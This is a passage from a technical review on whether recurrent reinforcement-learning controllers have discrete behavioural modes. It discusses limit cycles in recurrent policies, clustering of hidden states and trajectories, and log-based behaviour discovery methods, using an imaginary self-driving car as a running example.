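SCAMPER's designers gave it a two-way switch, but most recurrent policies have only a hidden state of continuous numbers, which may or may not fall into separate groups. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained such policies on mazes and video games and found that once a policy has solved its task, its hidden state settles into a loop. Anyone clustering hidden states needs to know whether these loops form separate groups or one continuous range.

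### A memory that survives the reset

The mazes are 10-by-10 grids in which each cell has a 30% chance of being an obstacle. The agent sees only the 3-by-3 block of cells around it and can move in four directions. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start of the same maze but keeps its hidden state, so it can use what it found on the first attempt to take a shorter route on the next. The games come from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels. The agent plays each level several times in a row, again keeping its hidden state between attempts.

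Li and colleagues used two training methods. Evolution strategies try many random variations of the network's weights and shift the weights towards those that scored well. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, follows an estimated gradient of the reward. The networks were of three kinds: plain recurrent networks like the odour tracker's; GRUs, which have gates that control how much of the old hidden state to keep; and Mamba, a newer design whose update is linear in the hidden state for any given input.

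After a few attempts, the agent repeats the same path, and its hidden state traces a closed curve on a PCA plot. The hidden state also returns to within about $10^{-5}$ of where it began in the full space, so the closed curve isn't an artefact of the plot.

To analyse these loops, the researchers combine the environment state $s_t$ and the hidden state $h_t$ into a joint state $x_t = (s_t, h_t)$. The joint state determines what happens next, apart from any randomness in the game or in the choice of action. The hidden state alone isn't enough, because the next observation depends on where the agent is. When the agent reaches the goal, the environment resets $s_t$ but not $h_t$. A limit cycle is an isolated closed path of the joint state that nearby paths approach. The odour-tracking study also used this term for its lost agents.

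### Do small differences shrink?

To check that the loops attract nearby paths, Li and colleagues ran each policy twice, the second time with a tiny change to the starting state, and tracked the distance $\delta_t$ between the two runs. The finite-time Lyapunov indicator is the average rate at which this distance grows over $K$ steps:

$$\lambda = \frac{\log(\delta_{t+K}/\delta_t)}{K-1}.$$

Only the first and last distances matter, because the intermediate ones cancel when the step-by-step changes are averaged. If the distance shrinks from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ over 1,000 steps, $\lambda$ is about −0.007. If it grows to $10^{-1}$ instead, $\lambda$ is about +0.005. $\lambda$ is negative when the two runs converge and positive when they drift apart.

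With $K=1000$, trained policies had values concentrated below zero in all three combinations tested: a GRU in mazes, and a GRU and a Mamba network in the game Jumper. Untrained networks with random weights had positive values, but whether an untrained network diverges can depend on the size of its weights. A one-unit network with the update $h_{t+1} = \tanh(0.5\,h_t)$ at least halves the difference between two hidden states at every step, whereas larger weights can make differences grow. A fairer comparison would use random networks with weights scaled to the size of the trained networks' weights.

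A negative value also doesn't distinguish loops from systems that settle to a standstill, which have one too. If a loop ran at its own pace, a push forwards along it would permanently shift its timing. Here the disturbed runs rejoin the original ones, which suggests that the observations control the loop's timing. Li and colleagues similarly explain that the agent keeps walking the same route, so it keeps receiving the same observations. A network in which small differences fade will then start to repeat in time with those observations.

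Under this explanation, the loops depend on the task repeating. Li and colleagues acknowledge that policies for tasks without episodes might instead settle to fixed points or behave chaotically. Even among the Procgen games, recovery from a push took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, where the agent must keep reacting to moving enemies or fish and its observations seldom repeat.

### Matching routes to loops

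Li and colleagues then asked whether similar routes produce similar loops. They turned each route into an image, brightest along the route and fading with distance, so that routes one cell apart give similar images. They represented each loop by its centroid, the average of the hidden states along it.

They compared the two using canonical correlation analysis. This method looks for one weighted sum of the image's numbers and one weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers that rise and fall together as closely as possible across all the examples. If $X$ holds the hidden states and $Y$ the images, one row per example, the first canonical correlation is

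$$\rho_1 = \max_{u,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xu,\, Yv).$$

The method then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. One pair might reflect the length of the route and another its direction.

With 20,000 examples per setting, the correlations stayed above 0.7 in all ten leading dimensions. For comparison, Li and colleagues built 10,000 artificial loops from a random network, constrained to output exactly the same actions as the trained agent. The correlations for these loops dropped sharply after the first three dimensions, so producing the right actions does not by itself explain the match.

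But the artificial loops consist of fresh random noise at every step, adjusted only to give the right action, so they contain no information about what the agent saw. An untrained network given the real observations would carry some information about the route, because different routes pass different obstacles. Without a comparison to such a network, it is unclear how much of the match comes from training and how much from having any memory. The route images also suit movement on a flat map. Li and colleagues note that extending them to a system such as a robot arm with many joints would be computationally difficult.

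Their injection test is stronger evidence because it changes the hidden state directly. A maze agent that starts with an empty memory typically needs about 250 steps to settle on its best path. When the researchers started the agent with a hidden state taken from a settled loop, the typical number fell to about 50. It stayed at about 50 when they kept the top canonical dimensions and randomised the rest, but returned to about 250 when they randomised only the top ones.

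So the same agent in the same maze acts differently depending on its hidden state, as the definition of a behavioural mode requires. "Searching" and "following a known route" seem good candidates for two modes. But the study analyses only the settled loops and leaves how the agent settles into them for future work, so we don't know whether it changes from searching to route-following abruptly or gradually.

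### Distinct regimes or one continuous range?

Li and colleagues write that different limit cycles "correspond to distinct behavioral regimes", but also that an agent can adjust its strategy by moving along "a continuous neural dynamics manifold", a smooth surface on which similar behaviours lie side by side. Both could be true. In a given maze, a limit cycle can be isolated, so that the hidden state returns to it after a small disturbance. If the maze changes slightly, the cycle may move slightly too, and across thousands of mazes the cycles could fill a continuous range.

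This is a problem for mode discovery, because k-means would divide such a range into clusters, as it did with the evenly spread speeds in the first section. If the settled routes ranged evenly from 8 to 28 steps and hidden states varied smoothly with route length, k-means with two clusters would place the boundary at about 18 steps. Routes of 17 and 19 steps would get different labels although the agent treats them almost alike, while routes of 8 and 17 steps would share one.

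The study's measurements don't show whether the range is continuous. Distances between routes correlated with distances between loops at 0.95 for a Mamba network in mazes, 0.85 for a Mamba network in Jumper, and 0.75 for a GRU in Jumper. Two tight, widely separated groups of routes that produced two tight, widely separated groups of loops would also give a correlation close to 1.

Recurrent networks can probably use either a continuum of hidden states or discrete modes, so each policy has to be tested individually. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) reports that a varied set of networks trained to remember a position on a circle all stored it on a continuous surface, along which the hidden state drifted only slowly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), Torre, Viscione and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the output of models that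 jump between discrete states.

### Four tests on an imaginary car

The imaginary car from the first section can show what such tests would look like. Let $m$, between 0 and 1, be the part of its hidden state that depends on recent traffic, and let $q$ be the traffic density, from 0 to 10 vehicles a minute. Consider three versions of the car:

- In the gradual car, $m$ moves a fifth of the way towards $1 - q/10$ every minute, and the car brakes $60 - 25m$ metres before a stationary lorry.
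- The threshold car has the same memory, but brakes at 60 metres if $m$ is below 0.5 and at 35 metres otherwise.
- The latching car brakes at $60 - 25m$ metres, but its memory can rest only at 0 or 1. Between 2 and 6 vehicles a minute, $m$ halves its distance to the nearer of the two every minute. In heavier traffic it always heads for 0, and in lighter traffic for 1.

The gradual car has no distinct modes. The other two each have an early-braking and a late-braking mode, but for different reasons.

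| Test | Gradual car | Threshold car | Latching car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled recordings with $m$ between 0.4 and 0.6, all densities equally common | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Where $m$ comes to rest at $q=4$ after a push to 0.1, and to 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 and 1 |
| Braking distance with $m$ set to 0.49, and to 0.51 | 47.75 m and 47.25 m | 60 m and 35 m | 47.75 m and 47.25 m |
| The same, after five minutes at $q=4$ | 45.9 m and 45.7 m | 35 m and 35 m | 59.6 m and 35.4 m |
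| Braking distance after 30 minutes at $q=4$, coming from heavy traffic, and from an empty road | 45 m and 45 m | 35 m and 35 m | 60 m and 35 m |

**Sparsely visited regions.** A gap between clusters suggests separate states only if the recordings include the conditions in between. If the gradual car's owner drove only in dense traffic and on deserted roads, its settled recordings would also form two groups with nothing between them. Conversely, the threshold car has two modes but no gap. With evenly spread recordings, k-means would put the border at 0.5, where the car happens to switch, but it would do the same if the car switched at 0.3.

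Returning to the same cluster after a small push does not by itself show that a controller has separate states. At $q=4$, the latching car recovers from a push from 0 to 0.1, but the gradual car also recovers from a push from 0.6 to 0.7, because the traffic keeps pulling $m$ back to 0.6. Recovery does rule out a continuous attractor, a memory that can hold any value along a line or ring. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) explains that such a memory recovers from pushes off the line or ring but not from pushes along it. Finding separate states requires applying pushes of many sizes while the input stays the same and counting the places where the hidden state comes to rest.

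**A jump in response.** As in the test from the first section, one loads hidden states from two clusters and compares the responses, but here both states must lie close to the border between the clusters. Comparing the averages of whole clusters isn't enough. If we cut the gradual car's evenly spread recordings at $m=0.5$, the two halves have average braking distances of 53.75 and 41.25 metres, even though nothing changes abruptly at the cut. One should also repeat the comparison after a delay, because the latching car shows no jump at first but a difference of 24 metres five minutes later.

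Neuroscientists have run similar tests. *Continuous or discrete attractors in neural circuits?* (2007) describes two experiments that recorded neural activity while a box gradually changed from one shape to another. In one experiment, the activity changed sharply at some point between the two shapes, and in the other it changed gradually.

A system shows hysteresis if its response to a steady input depends on whether the input rose or fell to that level. The latching car shows hysteresis. At four vehicles a minute, it brakes at 60 metres if traffic has thinned to that level and at 35 metres if traffic has built up to it. But any memory takes time to adjust, and this lag can look like hysteresis. One minute after the change, the gradual car brakes at 57 metres if traffic has thinned and at 37 metres if it has built up. After ten minutes the distances are 46.6 and 43.9 metres, and after half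 an hour they are both 45. A test for hysteresis therefore works only if the input stays constant until the controller has settled.

Real controllers may give less clear-cut results. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) describes discrete and continuous attractors as mathematical idealisations and suggests that natural networks probably lie between them. A latching car that slipped from 0 to 1 over an hour would pass the hysteresis test after 30 minutes and fail it after a day.

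### The loops that could not survive

One of Li and colleagues' checks is similar to the push test with many starting points. They started a trained network from each of 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed it the observations from one completed route. The network settled into many different stable loops, and in most of them its actions didn't match the route. They call the mismatched loops "ghost orbits", because in a real maze the wrong actions would lead to different observations and break the loop. The loops with the right actions formed small, isolated clusters.

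Li and colleagues use this check to show that resets alone don't produce valid loops. The check also suggests that the network's memory can latch, since identical observations lead to different lasting states with different actions. This is evidence against a purely continuous range like the gradual car's. However, most of these states may never occur in use, because random starting points can lie far from any state the agent reaches by itself.

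The valid loops raise a different problem for clustering. They can occupy separate regions of the hidden space even though, by construction, the agent takes the same actions along that route in all of them. A clustering algorithm could label these regions as separate modes. Testing whether they are would require showing the agent something unexpected in each region, such as a newly blocked corridor, and comparing its responses.

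The jump test can mislead in these mazes because the agent has only four moves, so any change in its choice is a jump, even if its hidden state and preferences change smoothly. The test would have to compare the probabilities the network assigns to the four moves. If these change gradually between neighbouring loops, the border between two clusters is probably arbitrary.

### Hidden states as value gradients

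A second account of recurrent memory also treats it as continuous. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, start from Pontryagin's minimum principle, a theorem about the best way to control a system over time. Let $V(x)$ be the lowest total future cost that a controller can achieve from state $x$. The gradient $\lambda = \nabla_x V$, called the co-state, gives the change in that cost for a small change in each part of the state. (It is unrelated to the Lyapunov indicator, which shares its symbol.) The best action $u$ minimises

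$$c(u) + u^\top g(x)^\top \lambda,$$

where $c(u)$ is the cost of the effort and $g(x)$ describes how the action moves the system. A controller doesn't need a full estimate of the state to choose well, because the co-state contains what matters for the action. Leeftink and colleagues propose that the hidden state plays this role.

If effort has a quadratic penalty, $c(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}Ru^2$, the best action is $u = -g\lambda/R$. With $g=1$ and $R=2$, a rise in $\lambda$ from 3 to 3.1 changes the action from −1.5 to −1.55. A hidden state that followed $\lambda$ would produce smoothly varying actions, and cluster borders would be arbitrary. If effort has no penalty but has an upper limit, the best action is always full effort in one direction or the other, and the direction flips when $g\lambda$ changes sign. If the penalty is proportional to the amount of effort, there is also a range of $g\lambda$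 in which the best action is to do nothing. So a smooth hidden state can produce two or three sharply different kinds of action, much as in the threshold car.

The evidence that ordinary training produces such hidden states is limited. Leeftink and colleagues trained networks to bring a simulated oscillator to rest while observing only one of its two variables. They tested how well a linear formula could recover the optimal co-state from the hidden state. The same kind of formula applied to the true state reached an $R^2$ of 0.870, so only a score above roughly that figure would show that a network stored more than an estimate of the state. Of six designs trained on reward alone, only S6, the type of update used in Mamba, clearly exceeded it, at 0.909. The GRU reached 0.870 and the LSTM, another gated network, 0.727. When the researchers added a training term that rewarded matching the co-state,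 the GRU rose to 0.950 and every design except one exceeded what the state alone could explain. For most networks trained in the usual way, a continuous estimate of the oscillator's state is therefore enough to explain the result.

Leeftink and colleagues note that the hidden state can match the value gradient only where $V$ is differentiable, meaning it has no kinks. Kinks are common where a controller has to choose between two plans. Suppose a robot is $y$ metres to the right of an obstacle's centre line (negative $y$ means left), and passing the obstacle costs $1+y$ on the left and $1-y$ on the right. For $y$ between −1 and 1, the lower cost is $1-|y|$, whose gradient jumps from 1 to −1 at $y=0$. A hidden state that followed the gradient would have to jump there too. States in which two plans cost about the same are therefore good places to look for a real border between modes.

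## Recorded behaviour alone: three methods that need no access to the network

Loading or perturbing a network's hidden state requires access to the network, but an accident investigator or regulator often has only logs of what the controller observed and did at each step. Three methods search such logs for kinds of behaviour. One labels single moments, another labels whole runs, and the third labels whole runs by a team of agents.

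### From logs to named behaviours

In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) try to improve on a method that explains an action by pointing to whole trajectories in the training data. Such explanations are vague because a long trajectory usually contains several behaviours. Their method first divides trajectories into behaviours, then matches single actions to them.

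A transformer, a network designed for sequences, reads up to 50 or 60 consecutive pairs of state and action. At each step it produces a vector $z_t$ that summarises the sequence so far, then replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a learned list of vectors called the codebook. A second network predicts the next states from these entries. Training adjusts both networks and the codebook until the predictions are good. Each time step is then labelled with the number of its codebook entry.

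The same behaviour can end up with several codes because small differences in the preceding steps change $z_t$. Rishav and colleagues therefore merge codes. They draw a graph with a node for each code $c_i$ and give the link from $c_i$ to $c_j$ the weight

$$w_{ij} = \text{Count}(c_i \to c_j) + \lambda \lVert c_i - c_j \rVert^2,$$

where the first term is the normalised frequency with which $c_j$ follows $c_i$. Spectral clustering then looks for groups of nodes with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. It adds the weights in both directions to get a matrix $S$, puts the row sums of $S$ on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and computes the eigenvectors of $D - S$. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues serve as coordinates for k-means, and the largest gap between eigenvalues sets the number of clusters.

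The second term of the weight is supposed to group similar codes, but as printed it does the opposite. For example, if two pairs of codes have the same transition frequency of 0.1 but squared distances of 0.5 and 4, then with $\lambda = 0.4$ the similar pair gets a weight of 0.3 and the dissimilar pair gets 1.7. This makes the algorithm less likely to separate the dissimilar pair. The formula may contain a misprint, but if the software uses it as printed, some clusters may combine codes that have little in common.

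### Ten, ten and twelve clusters

The first version of the study covers three sets of recordings of partly trained agents. One comes from Seaquest, one from HalfCheetah, and one from a small gridworld the researchers built, with two goals and a lava obstacle. The codebook had 16 entries for the gridworld and 128 for the other two.

The method returned ten clusters for Seaquest, ten for HalfCheetah and twelve for the gridworld. In Seaquest, the researchers named six clusters for moving left, moving right, moving down, filling up with oxygen, firing from one spot and being killed. They called three others "exploration variety" and the last a "transition stage". The gridworld clusters include crossing lava, approaching a goal, running into a wall and several kinds of exploration. Rishav and colleagues attribute the many exploration clusters to the agents being only partly trained and still trying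 things out a great deal.

Most of these names describe movements or situations. "Moving left" and "moving right" could both belong to one rule, such as "go towards the nearest diver", and being killed is an outcome rather than an action. Clusters are also hard to label by eye. For HalfCheetah, the study's list of behaviours describes cluster 1 as running on the hind legs, but the caption of a sample sequence describes it as running on the front legs. The researchers concede that some clusters are hard to verify visually and give gridworld cluster 5 as an example, although their list calls it "stuck at obstacle/wall".

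They also chose $\lambda$ so that people could interpret the clusters, using 0.4 for the gridworld, 0.6 for Seaquest and 0.7 for HalfCheetah. As with the number of clusters in the Atari graphs, this choice means that interpretable clusters can't be taken as evidence that the behaviour itself has interpretable parts.

### Attributing a single action

To explain single actions, the researchers train one policy on all the recordings and use behaviour cloning to train a separate imitator on each cluster, which means that each imitator learns to copy the actions recorded in its cluster. They then give the policy and every imitator the same state, and attribute the policy's action to the cluster whose imitator produces the closest action. Suppose the policy outputs the torques (0.5, 0.2), one imitator outputs (0.4, 0.2) and another outputs (0.5, 0.5). The mean squared errors are 0.005 and 0.045,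 so the method attributes the action to the first imitator's cluster. In games with a few discrete moves, the method compares move probabilities instead.

One imitator always comes closest to the controller's behaviour, even when none matches it well or all of them do. On an empty road, imitators of "following", "cruising" and "approaching a junction" might all output nearly the same throttle, so tiny training errors would determine the attribution. An assessor should therefore check how much closer the best imitator is than the second-best, as well as which one is best. An imitator may also have to act in states unlike any in its own cluster, where its output means little.

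This procedure explains a policy that the researchers trained on the logs, and that policy may not work like the controller that produced the logs. An assessor could attribute the logged actions directly, but would learn only which group of recorded moments an action resembles.

The first version supports the attributions with selected examples. In the later version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Rishav and colleagues cover four environments and report that their method beats trajectory-level baselines on fidelity, human preference and cluster coherence. Fidelity matters most to an assessor. Measuring it by how well the chosen imitator matches the action would be circular, because the method picks the imitator for that match. A more direct test would be to delete the segments in the chosen cluster, retrain the policy and check whether the action changes more than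 it does after deleting the same number of other segments.

People can prefer an explanation without being able to predict the agent any better. *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"* (Feng et al., 2024) repeated and extended the human study of the earlier trajectory-based method. It confirmed that the method works, but its results suggest that people find the explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments. A method that outperforms that baseline could therefore still give users of a complicated controller explanations they can't follow.

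### A policy as the centre of a cluster

Ordinary k-means represents a cluster by its average point. Hu, Wang and Du (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, represent it by a policy instead. Their first method, Policy-Guided K-means (PG-Kmeans), sorts $N$ runs into $K$ groups and fits one policy to each group. If $w_{ij}$ is 1 when run $i$ belongs to group $j$ and 0 otherwise, the aim is to maximise

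$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_{ij} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log P(a_{i,h} \mid s_{i,h}, \theta_j),$$

where $s_{i,h}$ and $a_{i,h}$ are the state and action at step $h$ of run $i$, and $\theta_j$ stands for the weights of policy $j$. The probabilities with which the environment moves from state to state don't appear, because they are the same for every policy.

The algorithm starts with random groups of runs and trains an imitator on each group. It then assigns each run to the imitator most likely to have produced its actions, retrains the imitators on the new groups, and repeats until no run changes group.

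For the imaginary car, suppose one imitator has learned to brake early and the other to brake late. In the log of one run, the car doesn't brake when a stationary lorry is 55 or 45 metres ahead, but brakes at 30 metres.

| Distance to lorry | Logged action | Probability under early braker | Probability under late braker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 m | No braking | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 45 m | No braking | 0.10 | 0.90 |
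| 30 m | Braking | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Whole run | | 0.0095 | 0.7695 |

The logarithms of the two products are −4.66 and −0.26, so the run goes in the late-braking group. The last moment doesn't affect this assignment because both imitators give it the same probability.

Of the clustering criteria discussed so far, this one comes closest to the definition of a behavioural mode, because the centre of each cluster is a rule for responding to observations. Runs are grouped by how the car responds to the scenery, so two runs through identical scenery can fall into different clusters and runs through different scenery can share one.

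However, every step counts equally, which can hide a rare but important difference. Suppose the run above also includes 100 steps of open road, on which the early braker gives each logged action a probability of 0.99 and the late braker, which was trained slightly less well, gives it 0.94. These steps add $100 \ln(0.99/0.94) \approx 5.2$ in favour of the early braker. This outweighs the late braker's lead of 4.4 from the lorry, so the run is put in the wrong group.

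The second method, the Centroid-Attracted Autoencoder (CAAE), avoids training a separate network for each group. An encoder compresses a whole run into a code $z$, and a decoder has to reproduce each action from $z$ and the current state. For each run, training minimises

$$-\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log P(a_h \mid s_h, z) + \alpha \min_j \lVert \mu_j - z \rVert^2,$$

so the code has to help predict the actions while staying close to one of the learned centres $\mu_j$. The network could satisfy the second term cheaply by shrinking all the codes and centres towards one point and enlarging them again in the decoder. Hu and colleagues add a term that keeps the centres apart, which raised the score on the Walker2d data from 0.65 to 0.88.

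### Recovering policies that were known in advance

They tested both methods on mixtures of runs from known policies. They scored the clusters by normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 1 if the clusters match the true policies exactly and 0 if knowing a run's cluster gives no information about its policy. For comparison, the table includes k-means on each run's total reward, and DEC, which compresses runs with a network and clusters the compressed versions.

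| Data set | PG-Kmeans | CAAE | Reward + k-means | DEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Hopper | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Ant | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Takeball | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.05 |
| Diagonal | 0.92 | 0.87 | – | 0.28 |
| Extra | 0.02 | 0.43 | – | 0.28 |
| Pathfollowing | 0.12 | 0.15 | – | 0.26 |

Each of the first four data sets combines runs of a simulated body under a moderately good policy with runs under an expert one. On HalfCheetah, total reward alone separates the two policies almost perfectly, so the result there is less impressive than it looks. Ant is a better test because reward hardly helps there, and both new methods still score above 0.9. Two other baselines did worse overall. K-means on the codes of a standard autoencoder never scored above 0.10, and SORL, an earlier method that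 also fits policies to groups of runs, did reasonably well only on Hopper (0.84) and Takeball (0.54).

Even so, telling two separately trained policies apart is easier than finding two modes of one network. The expert and the moderate policy probably move differently at almost every step, and each run comes entirely from one of them. The last two data sets look more like the mode problem. In Pathfollowing, three policies steer a ball to the same destination and differ only near the start. In Extra, one policy always visits two special cells of a grid, one never does and one ignores them, so the second and third policies can take nearly identical routes on some maps. Both methods did badly on these data sets. Hu and colleagues explain that when policies seldom conflict, a single network can imitate all of them with little loss. The same would hold for a driving controller that behaves abnormally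 only when it meets a lorry after ten minutes of empty road.

The high scores for PG-Kmeans also depend on repeated attempts. A single run succeeded half the time on HalfCheetah and a quarter of the time on Hopper. The researchers therefore ran it several times and kept the result with the highest $J$, which can be computed without knowing the true policies. If they used five attempts, as they did for DEC in the same comparison, at least one would succeed on Hopper with probability $1 - 0.75^5 \approx 0.76$, close to the 80% success rate they report. The Hopper score of 0.99 presumably excludes the 20% that failed.

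This way of choosing the best attempt doesn't work for CAAE. On Extra and Pathfollowing, its training loss did not correlate significantly with the NMI, so an assessor without the true labels could not tell from the loss that the clusters were wrong.

Hu and colleagues prove that PG-Kmeans always stops. $J$ rises in every round, and there are only finitely many ways to group the runs. The proof assumes that training always finds the best possible imitator for each group. Training a neural network doesn't ensure this, but in practice the algorithm stopped within 20 rounds. It can stop at a poor grouping, as many of the single attempts did.

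The algorithm was more reliable when it started with a few more groups than there were policies, then merged similar groups until the true number was left. An assessor looking for unknown modes won't know when to stop merging. On the gridworlds, though, even using three times as many groups as policies lowered the NMI by less than 0.1.

### Two perfect answers

Sometimes several groupings fit the logs equally well. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has two states and two actions. Suppose, in a version adapted to the car, that each run contains one meeting with a lorry, by day or by night, and the car brakes early or late. There are 25 runs of each of the four kinds.

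Two policies, "always early" and "always late", explain all 100 runs perfectly. So do "early by day, late by night" and "late by day, early by night". Each group in the first solution is split evenly between the two groups in the second, so the NMI between the solutions is 0. Both solutions reach the highest possible $J$, and recording more runs of the same kinds would not help choose between them.

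Longer runs would help. If a run includes a meeting by day and another by night, and the car brakes early both times, neither policy in the second pair can have produced it. Hu and colleagues describe the general problem as colouring a graph. Each run is a node, and a link joins two runs if they contain different actions in the same state. A colouring is valid if linked nodes have different colours, and each valid colouring shows one way the runs could be divided among deterministic policies. Short runs that seldom visit the same states produce few links, so there are many valid colourings.

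The ambiguity also appeared in an experiment with an abandoned version of Takeball, in which four numbered balls lay in random order at four fixed places and each of the four policies fetched the ball with its own number. From random starting groups, the algorithm nearly always grouped the runs by the ball's position instead of its number. Both groupings give exactly the same distribution of runs, but "go to the top left" is easier for a network to learn than "find ball 3 and go there". The algorithm grouped the runs by number only when its starting groups already had an NMI above 0.6 with the correct grouping.

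An operator who relied on the place-based description would expect a robot with the "top left" policy to return there after the balls moved, but the robot would go wherever its numbered ball was. To notice the problem, an assessor would need runs by the same robot with different arrangements of the balls, and a record of which robot made each run.

The peer-reviewed version, *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Du and Hu, 2026), keeps the analysis of ambiguity. It proposes using the clusters to select training data, order it into a curriculum and transfer policies. An ambiguous grouping may be good enough for these uses, since grouping by place still divides the data into simpler parts. A safety assessment depends more on which description is right.

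### Codes for a team

Behaviour can also belong to a group of agents. Two robots carrying a crate past a pillar have to choose the same side, and one robot's logs alone would not show that their choices match. MOHBA, a method for multi-agent logs, looks for both individual and group behaviour without access to the agents' policies or internal states.

From a recorded run $\tau$ of the whole team, an encoder $q$ infers an individual code $z_\alpha^i$ for each agent $i$ and a joint code $z_\omega$ for the team. Training maximises

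$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t,i} \log \pi^i(a^i_t \mid s_t, z^i_\alpha)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_\alpha, z_\omega \mid \tau)\,\big\|\,p(z_\alpha, z_\omega)\big)\Big].$$

The first part rewards individual codes from which the model can reproduce each agent's actions. The second penalizes codes that are improbable under the model's prior $p$. The joint code doesn't appear in the first part, so it can help only by making the individual codes easier to predict.

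For the crate, suppose the codes can take only the values "left" and "right", and the robots go left together in half of the runs and right together in the other half. Without a joint code, the prior treats the robots separately, so it gives each code a probability of 1/2 and each pair 1/4, for a penalty of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. A joint code with two equally likely values determines both individual codes, which reduces the penalty to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the robots chose their sides independently, a joint code would not reduce the penalty. The penalty therefore favours using the joint code when the agents' behaviours are related.

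Two robots' behaviours can be related without the robots coordinating. For example, both might follow a painted line on the floor and ignore each other. If the logs omit the line, the joint code will look the same as it would for robots that communicate. If the line were covered, the robots would pull the crate in different directions, which an operator relying on the code would not expect.

MOHBA can also detect when behaviour changes during training by comparing runs from different stages. This helps a developer find when a behaviour first appeared, but a change between two versions of a network is different from a mode switch within one run.

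### A switch in the middle of a run

In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) point out that explainable reinforcement learning has no formal definition of behaviour as a pattern of actions across many episodes. This may be why methods that label such different things are all described as discovering behaviours. The differences matter when a controller changes its rule mid-run.

Suppose the imaginary car meets a lorry in traffic and brakes early, then drives for ten minutes on an empty road, meets another lorry and brakes late. With the probabilities from the table, each imitator gives one meeting a probability of 0.7695 and the other 0.0095. The product is the same for both imitators, so small differences elsewhere in the run decide its label, and either label leaves out one of the car's two ways of braking.

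PG-Kmeans adds up its scores for single steps and gives each run one label, although Hu and colleagues write that scoring single steps means it can capture fine distinctions within mixed or concatenated trajectories. CAAE and MOHBA also give each run one code, or one per agent, with no time index.

An assessor could learn more from PG-Kmeans by plotting the difference between the two imitators' scores over time. In this example, the early-braking imitator would score 4.4 higher at the first lorry, and the late-braking one would score 4.4 higher at the second. The imitators would first have to learn from runs that don't mix the two modes, or from logs cut into single meetings with a lorry, which the assessor could only make by knowing that lorries matter.

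Rishav and colleagues label every step, so their method can register a change within a run. But the encoder looks back only 50 or 60 steps, which is five or six seconds in a log with ten records a second, far too short to include the ten minutes of empty road. The method could label early and late braking differently once the lorry is in view and the car has or hasn't braked, but this would be too late to warn the driver. Clustering hidden activations, as in the Mountain Car study, could in principle find the difference while the road is still empty.

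### Different controllers, identical logs

Better algorithms can't remove every limit of log analysis. The probability of a run is

$$P(\tau) = P(s_1)\,\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where the policy may use everything it has seen so far. If two controllers give the same probabilities to every action after every history that occurs in the logs, the logs are equally probable under both. No method can then use the logs to tell which controller produced them, even if one controller has two modes and the other has none.

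The gradual, threshold and latching cars from the previous section would produce practically identical logs if they were recorded meeting lorries only after long drives on empty roads or in traffic of ten vehicles a minute.

The assessor may not need the network to tell the three cars apart. A few recordings made after heavy traffic had thinned to four vehicles a minute and stayed there would be enough, so an assessor should ask for logs from intermediate conditions as well as more logs.

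Existing logs can also contain evidence of memory. The assessor can collect moments with nearly the same observation and check whether earlier events predict the next action. If the car brakes at 55 metres after traffic but not after an empty road, with the same speed and the same view ahead, then either the controller has stored information about the traffic or it is responding to an input missing from the logs. An unlogged rain sensor, for example, could produce the same pattern if the empty stretches happened to be wet. The assessor therefore needs a complete list of the controller's inputs before treating two clusters as modes. This list is usually easier to get from a manufacturer than the network's weights.

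## Options and skills as candidate modes

In the Atari graphs, a skill was any move from one activation cluster to another. Hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses among behaviours that last many steps, has a stricter notion called an option. Lakshminaravanan, Kumar and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Option Discovery in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Spatio-Temporal Clustering*, use the standard definition, which comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh's work of 1999. An option is a triple

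$$O = (I, \mu, \beta).$$

The start set $I$ contains the states in which the option can begin. The internal policy $\mu(s,a)$ gives the preference for action $a$ in state $s$ while the option is running. The stopping rule $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches state $s$.

An option looks a lot like a behavioural mode, because $\mu$ is a rule for responding to inputs and stays in force until $\beta$ ends it. Late braking in the imaginary car could be an option that starts after ten minutes of empty road, brakes 35 metres before a stationary lorry, and stops once the car has met some traffic. Two options can also prescribe different actions in the same state, so the identity of the running option works as a memory, much like the hidden state in the definition of a mode.

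Options can describe any controller in trivial ways. The whole policy can be a single option that starts anywhere and never stops, or every action can be an option that lasts one step. Describing a controller with options is therefore not evidence of modes unless there is a reason to prefer that description to the alternatives.

Researchers also use "option discovery" and "skill discovery" for two different activities. Some train a new policy to have many skills, each selected by an input code. Others try to recover the options behind recorded behaviour. Only recovered options can describe an existing controller. For example, a manufacturer could not find out when its existing car brakes late by training a second network with 50 driving skills.

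### Training new skills: DIAYN

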